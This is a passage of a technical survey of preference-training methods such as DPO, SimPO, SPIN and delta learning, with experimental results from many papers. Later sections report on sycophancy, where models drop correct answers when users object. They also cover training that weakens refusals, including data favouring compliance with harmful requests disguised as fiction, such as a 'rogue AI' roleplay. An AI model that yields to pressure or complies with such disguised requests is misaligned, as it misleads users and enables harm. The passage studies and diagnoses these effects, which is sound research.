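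Cha and Cho also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes on pairs whose chosen response is very rare under the reference. This cannot happen at the start of ordinary training, when the policy equals the reference and the σ factor is 0.5 on every pair. The factor shrinks only after training has made the chosen response much more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference. The more likely problem for rare behaviors is that they seldom appear in the data, at least when the model itself generates the answers.

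### Whether DPO assumes a well-aligned reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) here means training a reward model on preferences and then maximizing its reward under a KL anchor. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that DPO has the same objective as RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A sufficiently bad reference breaks this condition, and DPO would then be optimizing a different objective.

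In the three-answer example, C's reward is 1 higher than B's, so people prefer C 73% of the time. The optimal RLHF policy at β = 1 still slightly favors B, so the condition fails. But C's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1, so DPO's formula correctly predicts that people prefer C with probability σ(1), or 73%. With enough data on all three answers, the RLHF policy also minimizes the DPO loss, so the two methods still agree and both keep B ahead of C.

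The original derivation requires only that the preferred response gain more than the other relative to the reference, not that the policy rank it first. The optimal policy always meets this requirement because the gain is proportional to the reward. Yang and colleagues are right that DPO can reach a low loss while the policy still favors the worse answer. They attribute this to a difference between DPO and RLHF, but the example shows that it can also come from the anchor that both share. Their method adds a bonus for ranking the preferred response first. It scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, against 28.9% for DPO. The new objective may well be better, but it is no longer the one that RLHF maximizes.

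One of the derivation's two other assumptions is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's choices can be inconsistent and can depend on context. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. RLHF with an ordinary reward model relies on the same assumption, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer it to DPO.

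The data must also cover the answers. Suppose the dataset compares only C with A, and training produces a policy with probabilities of 0.008 for A, 0.982 for B and 0.01 for C. C has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, but A has fallen even further, so the implicit reward gap is still 2 and the DPO loss is the same as at the true optimum. RLHF's objective, however, is 0.77 for the optimum and −0.10 for this policy, because this policy's KL divergence is 1.11 instead of 0.30. DPO's anchor directly restrains only the odds between answers that appear in pairs, so probability can flow to answers outside the data, such as B.

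### When both answers become less likely

This happens in real training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the chosen responses become less probable on average even as the loss falls. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

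A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no. Tokens whose vectors point in that direction gain probability, even if they mean the opposite of "No".

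The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had shifted probability from refusals to answers that complied.

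To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues scored each pair by comparing the model's internal states as it processed the two responses. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed states, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. Training on high-scoring pairs lowered the probability of chosen responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for response length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less.

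Displacement is often harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of that probability moved to other spellings of "yes". DPO has also improved many chat models despite displacement. The danger is greatest when the two responses are alike in the way the developer cares about, such as when both are refusals. DPO needs pairs that differ in that way, and a better reference model would not provide them.

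### Removing the reference

If the earlier checkpoint were essential, losses without it should fail. *SimPO* (2024) replaces the implicit reward with β times the average log-probability per token under the policy alone, and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin, γ:

> −log σ( β · avg log π(chosen) − β · avg log π(rejected) − γ )

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that the purpose is to make the reward rank answers in the same order as the model's own likelihoods, which DPO's reward often does not do. Averaging over tokens also removes the automatic penalty on long answers. Another method, ORPO, adds a term to ordinary SFT that raises the odds, π/(1 − π), of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

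These losses work, though not equally well, and the advantage of dropping the reference varies a lot with the setup. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. SimPO scored 46.0% and DPO 40.9%. Yang and colleagues used the same starting model but a different version of the data, and found a much smaller gap, with SimPO at 25.9%, DPO at 25.1% and ORPO at 17.3%. On Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights, SimPO beat DPO by 1.7 points with the length correction but trailed it by 2.8 without it.

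SimPO also changes three things at once, because it removes the reference, averages over tokens and adds a margin. HyPO gives a somewhat cleaner comparison because it keeps DPO's loss and ignores the reference only where the reference favors the rejected response. Averaged across the length-corrected and raw scores of two Llama-3 models, DPO scored 32.1%, SimPO 36.5% and this basic version of HyPO 36.8%. Ignoring the reference only on the pairs it got wrong helped about as much as SimPO's three changes combined.

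The full version of HyPO adds a fixed margin and uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference instead of the SFT checkpoint. It averaged 41.0%. Going back to the SFT checkpoint lowered the average by 4.1 points, while dropping the margin lowered it by 1.5. So a reference is not necessary for learning from preferences, but a good one can help considerably. The best reference here differed from the policy's starting point, which means some answers had nonzero implicit rewards before training began.

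Removing the reference, like dropping the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, leaves no term in the loss that measures drift from the earlier model. Lambert thinks the choice among these losses matters far less than the base model and the data.

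## Training a model to prefer better answers over an earlier or weaker model's

DPO needs pairs of answers with the better one labeled, usually by a person or a strong model. Several methods keep DPO's loss nearly unchanged but label each answer according to its source. The rejected answer comes from an earlier or weaker model, and the chosen answer comes from a source that is better on average.

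### Preferring the dataset to the model's last attempt

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN that needs only the example answers a developer has already used for SFT. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the dataset.
2. For each prompt, the dataset's answer becomes the chosen response and the model's own answer the rejected one.
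3. The developer trains a new model on these pairs, with the current model as the reference.
4. The new model replaces the current one, and the next round begins.

The same checkpoint is therefore both the contrast model and the reference model, and it moves forward every round. With the logistic loss that Chen and colleagues use, the objective has the same form as DPO's, with a constant λ in place of β. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new model is

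> p_new ∝ p_old · (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Suppose the dataset corrects a user's mistake 90% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time, so the odds of a correction are 9 and 1. At λ = 2, the first round multiplies the model's odds by √9 = 3, which gives 75%. The second round gives 84%, and later rounds approach 90%. At λ = 1 a single round would be enough, and at smaller values each round overshoots.

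The loop stops when the model matches the data. At that point each answer is as likely to be the chosen response as the rejected one. Favoring one answer over another would lower the loss on pairs in that order but raise it by more on the equally common reversed pairs, so the loss is lowest when the model doesn't change. Chen and colleagues also prove that as long as the model's distribution differs from the data's, training at some value of λ will change the model. Both results assume that the network can represent the data's distribution.

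The same argument implies a limit on SPIN, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A perfect SPIN run ends with the model imitating the dataset, as perfect SFT would, so any advantage over SFT has to come from imitating the dataset more closely in practice.

In their experiments it did get closer. They started from a 7-billion-weight model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a large set of dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from that set. Four rounds raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and the score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of 10, from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the benchmark average, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added progressively less. Two more passes of ordinary SFT added under one point. Extra passes over the first round's pairs didn't match the second round either, so replacing the rejected answers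 with fresh ones helped.

Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so SPIN was getting more out of a stronger model's answers. The results therefore do not show that a model can improve without a better source of answers.

### Keeping the rejected answers bad

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, so no dataset limits it. But as the model improves, its worst answers improve too. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge. Over four rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike.

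This matters because the direction of a DPO update is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most

> C · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

where the h's are the internal representations of the two answers and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the update vanishes, provided C does not grow to compensate. The bound does not predict how quickly that happens in a real run, so the measured ninefold drop is the better evidence of a practical problem.

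Their remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes bad answers from the initial SFT checkpoint. For each prompt, the current and initial models each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen. The chosen response is the current model's best. The rejected response is the initial model's worst, unless one of the current model's answers scores as low or lower. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

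Because each round trains two models, Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of the full method against four of the others. The table gives each method's best score from any round, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 5.96 | 8.73 | 6.3 |
| SPIN | 6.83 | 8.93 | 4.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 19.69 | 19.92 | 9.4 |
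| Rejected answers from the initial model, no future model | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
| Full method | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

Nearly all of the gain over self-rewarding in the first column comes from using the old checkpoint's answers. Some of the gain reflects length, since the full method's answers were about 10% longer than self-rewarding's, but 8 points remain after correcting for length. The gain also varies by model. Without the length correction, the full method beat self-rewarding by almost 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by less than one on Llama-3.1-70B.

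SPIN did poorly here. Three of its four rounds scored below the starting point on AlpacaEval, and even its best Arena-Hard score was lower than the SFT model's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chosen answers, which are fixed and so cannot improve along with the model. They also tried a version of SPIN that rejected the lowest-scoring of several answers, but it reached only 7.20 on AlpacaEval. Evidently, making the rejected answer worse was not enough when the model had little to gain from the chosen one.

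### The delta learning hypothesis

It would be natural to conclude that the chosen answers must be better than what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that they need not be. Their hypothesis is that there are naturally occurring pairs, with the chosen response better than the rejected one, that meet two conditions:

- The chosen response is no better than the model's own current answers, so SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing.
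- Preference training on the pair nevertheless improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. In delta learning, the model learns from that difference how to improve, and it can do so even when its own answers are already better than both.

Their simplest test defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training. Geng and colleagues then trained it on answers with only two or three:

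| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

SFT lowered the model's number of bold sections toward the number in its examples, while DPO raised it far above that. The two control runs rule out that DPO adds bold sections however the pairs are labeled. But an answer with 81 sections is absurd, since nearly every word is a new heading. The pairs taught the model that more sections were better, but not how many were enough.

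In a second test, of general quality, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's raised its average across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, even though the 8B model had written every chosen answer.

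### Matching a recipe built on stronger models

Geng and colleagues next tested the idea on Tülu 3, a full, open post-training recipe from Ai2. Its preference data come from strong models with up to 72 billion weights, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8B SFT checkpoint, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

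The SFT checkpoint averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original preference data raised this to 63.0, and training on the small models' pairs raised it to 63.4. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B raised the checkpoint's average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model, which wrote the chosen answers, averaged only 45.8. When GPT-4o relabeled the best pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9, so size was evidently a good enough guide to quality, at least within this family.

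However, the model that supplied the chosen answers was weaker only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH and the SFT checkpoint scored 31.2, so the checkpoint's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a model that is better at math. IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 there and the checkpoint 71.3, yet training on pairs that favored Qwen's answers raised the checkpoint to 78.6. Similarly, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on grade-school math, slightly below the checkpoint's 76.0, and training on pairs that favored Llama's answers raised the checkpoint to 81.5.

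Geng and colleagues tested how much better the chosen answers should be than the rejected ones. They built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped, but brought little further benefit once they reached the trained model's own level.

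Training on two datasets left the 8B model worse than it was without preference training. In both, Qwen 72B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 32B or 14B wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that training pushed the 8B model away from good behavior because even the rejected answers were far better than its own. If so, the model that writes the rejected answers can be too good, even when a better model writes the chosen ones.

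### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a vector θ of d numbers. It labels an input x as 1 if the inner product of θ and x is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise. Another vector, θ*, gives the true labels. The inputs are random and equally likely to point in any direction, so a model's error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180°. A model that is 80% accurate is 36° from θ*.

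The student, θ₀, learns from two teachers, the better one θ_c and the worse one θ_r. For each input, training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. When they disagree, the update is x if the better teacher's label is 1 and −x if it is 0. Averaged over all inputs, the update points in the direction

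> v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

Let α_c, α_r and α₀ be the cosines of the angles that the first teacher, the second teacher and the student make with θ*. The component of v along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however inaccurate both are.

But v also contains the teachers' errors. A small step along v improves the student only if

> (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨e₀, e_v⟩ > 0

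where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's vector, scaled to length 1, and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets better. The second is large when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. With many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually close to zero.

Geng and colleagues give an example in which the student is 80% accurate and the two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The signal is 0.096, while the error term is typically about 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions. They prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

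The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. If the three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, as they nearly are for random teachers, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. The student benefits only if training stops early, because v gradually outweighs what the student started with, and the student's accuracy falls toward 57%, below either teacher's.

In the same geometry, the student can gain much more when the teachers make similar mistakes, because these cancel in v. If the two teachers' errors pointed in exactly the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's, the student would peak at about 87%. This may be one reason to take both models from the same family. The result also fits the image-model experiments described earlier, in which the weaker version had the same faults to a greater degree. Language models are far more complicated than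 this classifier, so the proof helps explain how the method can work but shouldn't be used to predict how much it will help.

### How Olmo 3 used the method

Ettinger and colleagues adopted delta learning for Olmo 3 partly because few models with open reasoning traces were available. The usual approach needs many different models, because a judge compares their answers. For the Think version, they took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, both with their reasoning included. They removed faulty responses only from the chosen side, since a mistake in a rejected response may add useful contrast.

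They tested the pairs on a development version of the 7B model:

| Model | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further training the model to imitate Qwen's responses made it worse on every test, but the same responses were useful when the model was trained to prefer each one over a bad answer. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the SFT data had already taught the model whatever it could learn by imitating Qwen.

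Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these tests and was much stronger than the model in training, so this differs somewhat from the case Geng and colleagues described. The result is good evidence that contrast can help where imitation fails, but it is less informative about whether weak answers can improve a strong model.

Math and coding scores improved most, while instruction following fell by 4.5 points. The final 32B Think model showed the same pattern between its SFT and DPO checkpoints. Its score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025 and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval. Reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded following instructions, later more than made up for this drop.

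Reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from the DPO checkpoint. After 1,000 updates, a 7B model that went through DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one that skipped DPO, though each score comes from a single run. The DPO model also did better on AIME problems when only one of up to 32 attempts had to be right. That suggests it could solve problems the SFT model rarely or never solved, rather than just solving the same problems more consistently.

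For the Instruct version, Ettinger and colleagues turned reasoning off and added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first judged pairs came from better models than those used for an older Olmo dataset, but the results were no better and sometimes worse. They concluded that the answers were all too good to provide a contrast. They then had weak models contribute answers to every prompt, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. After that change, the judged pairs clearly beat the older data, and combining them with the Qwen pairs worked better than using either alone.

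More pairs did not always help, so they tuned the size of the dataset. In the chat data, they also limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens, because the larger Qwen model wrote longer answers and the trained model was learning to be wordy.

### Later tests of the idea

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested delta learning on an 8B reasoning model. Training it to prefer a 7B model's unchecked answers over a 3B model's helped about as much as training it on pairs of verified right and wrong answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the 7B model with stronger ones, while still using the 3B model for the rejected answers, steadily improved science and coding scores but hardly changed math scores, even though all the training problems were in math.

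Lee and colleagues also took pairs of responses from a single 4B model and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. The trained model's math score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% however the pairs were sorted, even when training preferred wrong answers to right ones. They infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That is possible, but preferring wrong answers should, if anything, favor worse reasoning. Some of the gain may come from preference training on reasoning traces, regardless of which trace is labeled better.

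Using several pairs of weak models can help more than using one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained a separate small set of added weights on each pair's data and then merged the sets. With three pairs, this raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair did. With four pairs, it raised the model's score on search tasks by 7.3 points, 4.3 more than the best single pair did. Mixing all the data in one training run did worse than the best single pair. On the search tasks, DPO cut the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. Switching to ORPO, which includes an SFT term, fixed this.

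*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable results. The researchers took a preference dataset built using a judge and answers from many models, and replaced the answers with those from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. On the 1B Olmo 2 model, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, also did worse with single-pair data than with the original data.

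This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data on the 7B Olmo 2 model, at 55.0 to 54.8. The two studies used different models, pairs and losses, and no experiment has yet isolated which difference matters. Curci and colleagues attribute the shortfall to stylistic habits that reveal which model wrote an answer, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can also spread through such pairs. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of the four models they trained improved on the single-pair average, but all remained well short of the judged data.

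## What the gap between two models teaches besides quality

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference between the two models predicts the label. Preference training then rewards all of those differences, whether or not the developer wanted them.

This follows from the DPO loss. Call the probabilities that the two teachers give an answer p_C (for the teacher writing chosen responses) and p_R (for the one writing rejected responses). Given two answers, a and b, one from each teacher, the odds that a is the chosen one are p_C(a)·p_R(b) to p_C(b)·p_R(a). The logarithm of these odds is log(p_C/p_R) for a minus log(p_C/p_R) for b. With unlimited data, the loss is therefore lowest when each answer's implicit reward equals log(p_C/p_R) plus a constant, which gives the policy

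> π ∝ π₀ · (p_C / p_R)^(1/β)

This formula raises the probability of a correct answer only because the better teacher gives it more often than the worse one, and it raises the probability of a formatting habit for the same reason. Suppose the better teacher puts a table in 20% of its answers and the worse one in 5%, and they are otherwise alike. The better teacher's odds of using a table are then 4.75 times the worse one's. At β = 1, a policy that initially used tables in 10% of its answers would end up using them in 35%, more than either teacher does.

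### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues measured one form of it by asking each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then objecting to its answer. The 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The score covers 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. It is the share of those answers that a model then changed to wrong ones, averaged over the objections.

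The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct changed 12% of its correct answers. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. About half of the model's preference data, called Dolci, consists of delta learning pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest, choosing among answers from 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each of these two kinds of pairs separately, and the rate was 21% with the judged pairs and 35% with the Qwen pairs (38.1% in their detailed results). When they reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

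They then trained 15 more models on the same prompts, with answers from other pairs of teachers, always from the same family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' own rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). A selection of the pairs shows the pattern, with each teacher's own rate in parentheses:

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Student's rate |
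|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B gives in far more often than Qwen3 32B, yet its student gave in less than half as often as the student in the first row. The gap between the teachers therefore matters more than how often either one gives in. The OLMo 2 pairs are a useful check because the larger model is less sycophantic there. Preferring the larger model left the student's rate close to where it started, while preferring the smaller one raised it.

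However, the fit depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, which is a teacher in six of the 16 pairs, counting the original one. The published rates for the other ten pairs give an R² of only about 0.2. Qwen3 0.6B's low rate also may not reflect firmness, because the model gave in 59% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer instead of just objecting.

The students' results also depend on whether the user names an answer. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time at the SFT checkpoint and 96.7% after DPO. Training Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint on Qwen pairs raised the rate for vague objections from 11% to 27% but lowered the rate for named answers from 71% to 60%. The students may therefore be learning partly from Qwen3 32B how to act on a complaint, which is useful when the complaint is right, but the test includes only cases where it is wrong.

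The effect also appears with preference losses other than DPO. Blank and colleagues trained on Dolci with six others (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), and the resulting rates ran from 32% to 44%. ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, so the transfer does not depend on one. SFT on the chosen responses alone gave 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Contrasting a sycophantic teacher with a less sycophantic one passes on more of the trait than imitating the sycophantic teacher alone.

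### A signal without examples

None of the pairs demonstrates the behavior. Only 4% of Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses accept the correction and differ only in quality. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response endorsed the user's view, and about 6% of both chosen and rejected responses did so. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, the data train models to correct users.

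To find the pairs responsible, Blank and colleagues then measured the difference between each pair's two responses in the model's internal activations. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change that DPO had made on the test questions. Removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs are enough to bring the sycophancy rate to 31%, and the filtered dataset was still much larger than that.

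A second test avoids this problem by comparing sets of the same size. It uses the 25,000 Qwen pairs whose chosen responses became most likely, relative to the rejected ones, when a prompt told the model to yield to social pressure. With Olmo's usual training settings, these pairs made the student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. The sycophancy rate also climbs steadily as random pairs are added, from 14% with 10,000 to 33% with 100,000.

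Both results suggest that each pair contributes a little. Each update moves the weights slightly toward Qwen3 32B's way of answering and away from Qwen3 0.6B's. This shift apparently also affects how the model handles objections, even when the pair is about something else.

### Predicting the label from a writer's habits

For visible habits, Curci and colleagues give a formula for how well a single feature predicts which response is the chosen one. Suppose the better teacher uses bullet points in a fraction p_c of its answers and the worse one in a fraction p_r. Someone who knows nothing else guesses that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and flips a coin when both or neither have them. The guess is right with probability

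> p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

If the worse teacher uses more bullet points, the guesser picks the response without them, so in general the accuracy is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|, where p_c and p_r are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have bullet points. If the better teacher uses them in 80% of responses and the worse one in 30%, only the chosen response has bullet points in 56% of pairs, and the two match in 38%. The guesser is right in all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

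The same formula applies to correctness. If the better teacher is right 80% of the time and the worse one 70%, correctness predicts the label with only 55% accuracy. Bullet points then predict the label much better than correctness does. More data does not help, because the gap between the teachers stays the same.

An average can also hide the problem. A teacher might use bullets 50 percentage points more often than its partner in math and 50 less often in code. Over an even mix of the two subjects, bullets alone don't help predict the label, but a model that can tell math from code can still use them to predict it 75% of the time.

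With many generators, the model that uses more bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. If the choice between responses does not depend on bullet points, the average gap is zero and the accuracy falls to ½. Pooling generators does not remove a bias that better models share, such as a tendency to write longer answers.

Curci and colleagues found large gaps in length and formatting between real pairs of models. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B 82% of the time, while in the original judged dataset the chosen response was longer 55% of the time. They also trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, excluding length, of answers to grade-school math problems. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, it scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time, and for another pair of models, it did so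 100% of the time.

During DPO, the models learned to rank single-pair data about 27% more accurately than the judged data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. That fits the idea that they were learning to recognize which model wrote a response. But Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they have not shown that these differences caused the poor results.

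### Why delta learning worked in one study and failed in another

Geng and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models worked as well as judged data, but Curci and colleagues found that it did much worse. The generator-bias formula does not explain the conflict, since Geng and colleagues' data also came from just two models.

One possible explanation is that some of the rejected responses were too good. Geng and colleagues had found that training could hurt when even the rejected responses were far better than the student's own. Curci and colleagues trained a student, the 1B OLMo 2 model, on five single-pair datasets. In two of them, the rejected responses came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the finished version of the same model, which scores 67% on grade-school math compared with the student's 52%. In a third, they came from Gemma 2 9B. Training on these three datasets lowered the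 student's average by 0.44 to 0.88 points. Training on the other two, whose rejected responses came from Qwen3 0.6B, raised it by 0.46 and 0.67 points.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Even the better two fell far short of the judged data's gain of 4.80 points. For another student, Qwen2 1.5B, the pair of OLMo 2 32B and 1B worked best, adding 1.32 points. The training settings may also matter. Single-pair data often damaged the models at learning rates that suited the judged data, so Curci and colleagues tried lower rates for the single-pair data. A very low rate avoids the damage but leaves the model nearly unchanged, which would produce results close to zero.

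### Pairs that favor harmful compliance

Some unwanted lessons are visible in the preference pairs themselves. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, searched Dolci for such pairs before training on it. They mainly used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, many of which match recognizable concepts. They predicted that DPO would strengthen the groups of features that were more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions closely matched the actual changes, with an R² of 0.9.

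One predicted change was weaker refusals. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Many of these requests are disguised as fiction. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in a world without ethics. After DPO, models with 7 to 70 billion weights complied with more harmful requests than their SFT checkpoints did, though the largest trained on Tülu 3's data instead of Dolci. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general shift toward compliance. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, agrees that individual pairs in it account for part of the decline in safety.

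Goodfire had found a similar problem in the preference data for OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but the DPO checkpoint often complied. Without the formatting instruction, both refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes three ways to fix this by editing the data and retraining:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful compliance |
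|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs most similar to the behavior | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the answers of the four worst of 20 generators | 84% |

Swapping labels slightly reduced math scores, but the other two changes did not. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

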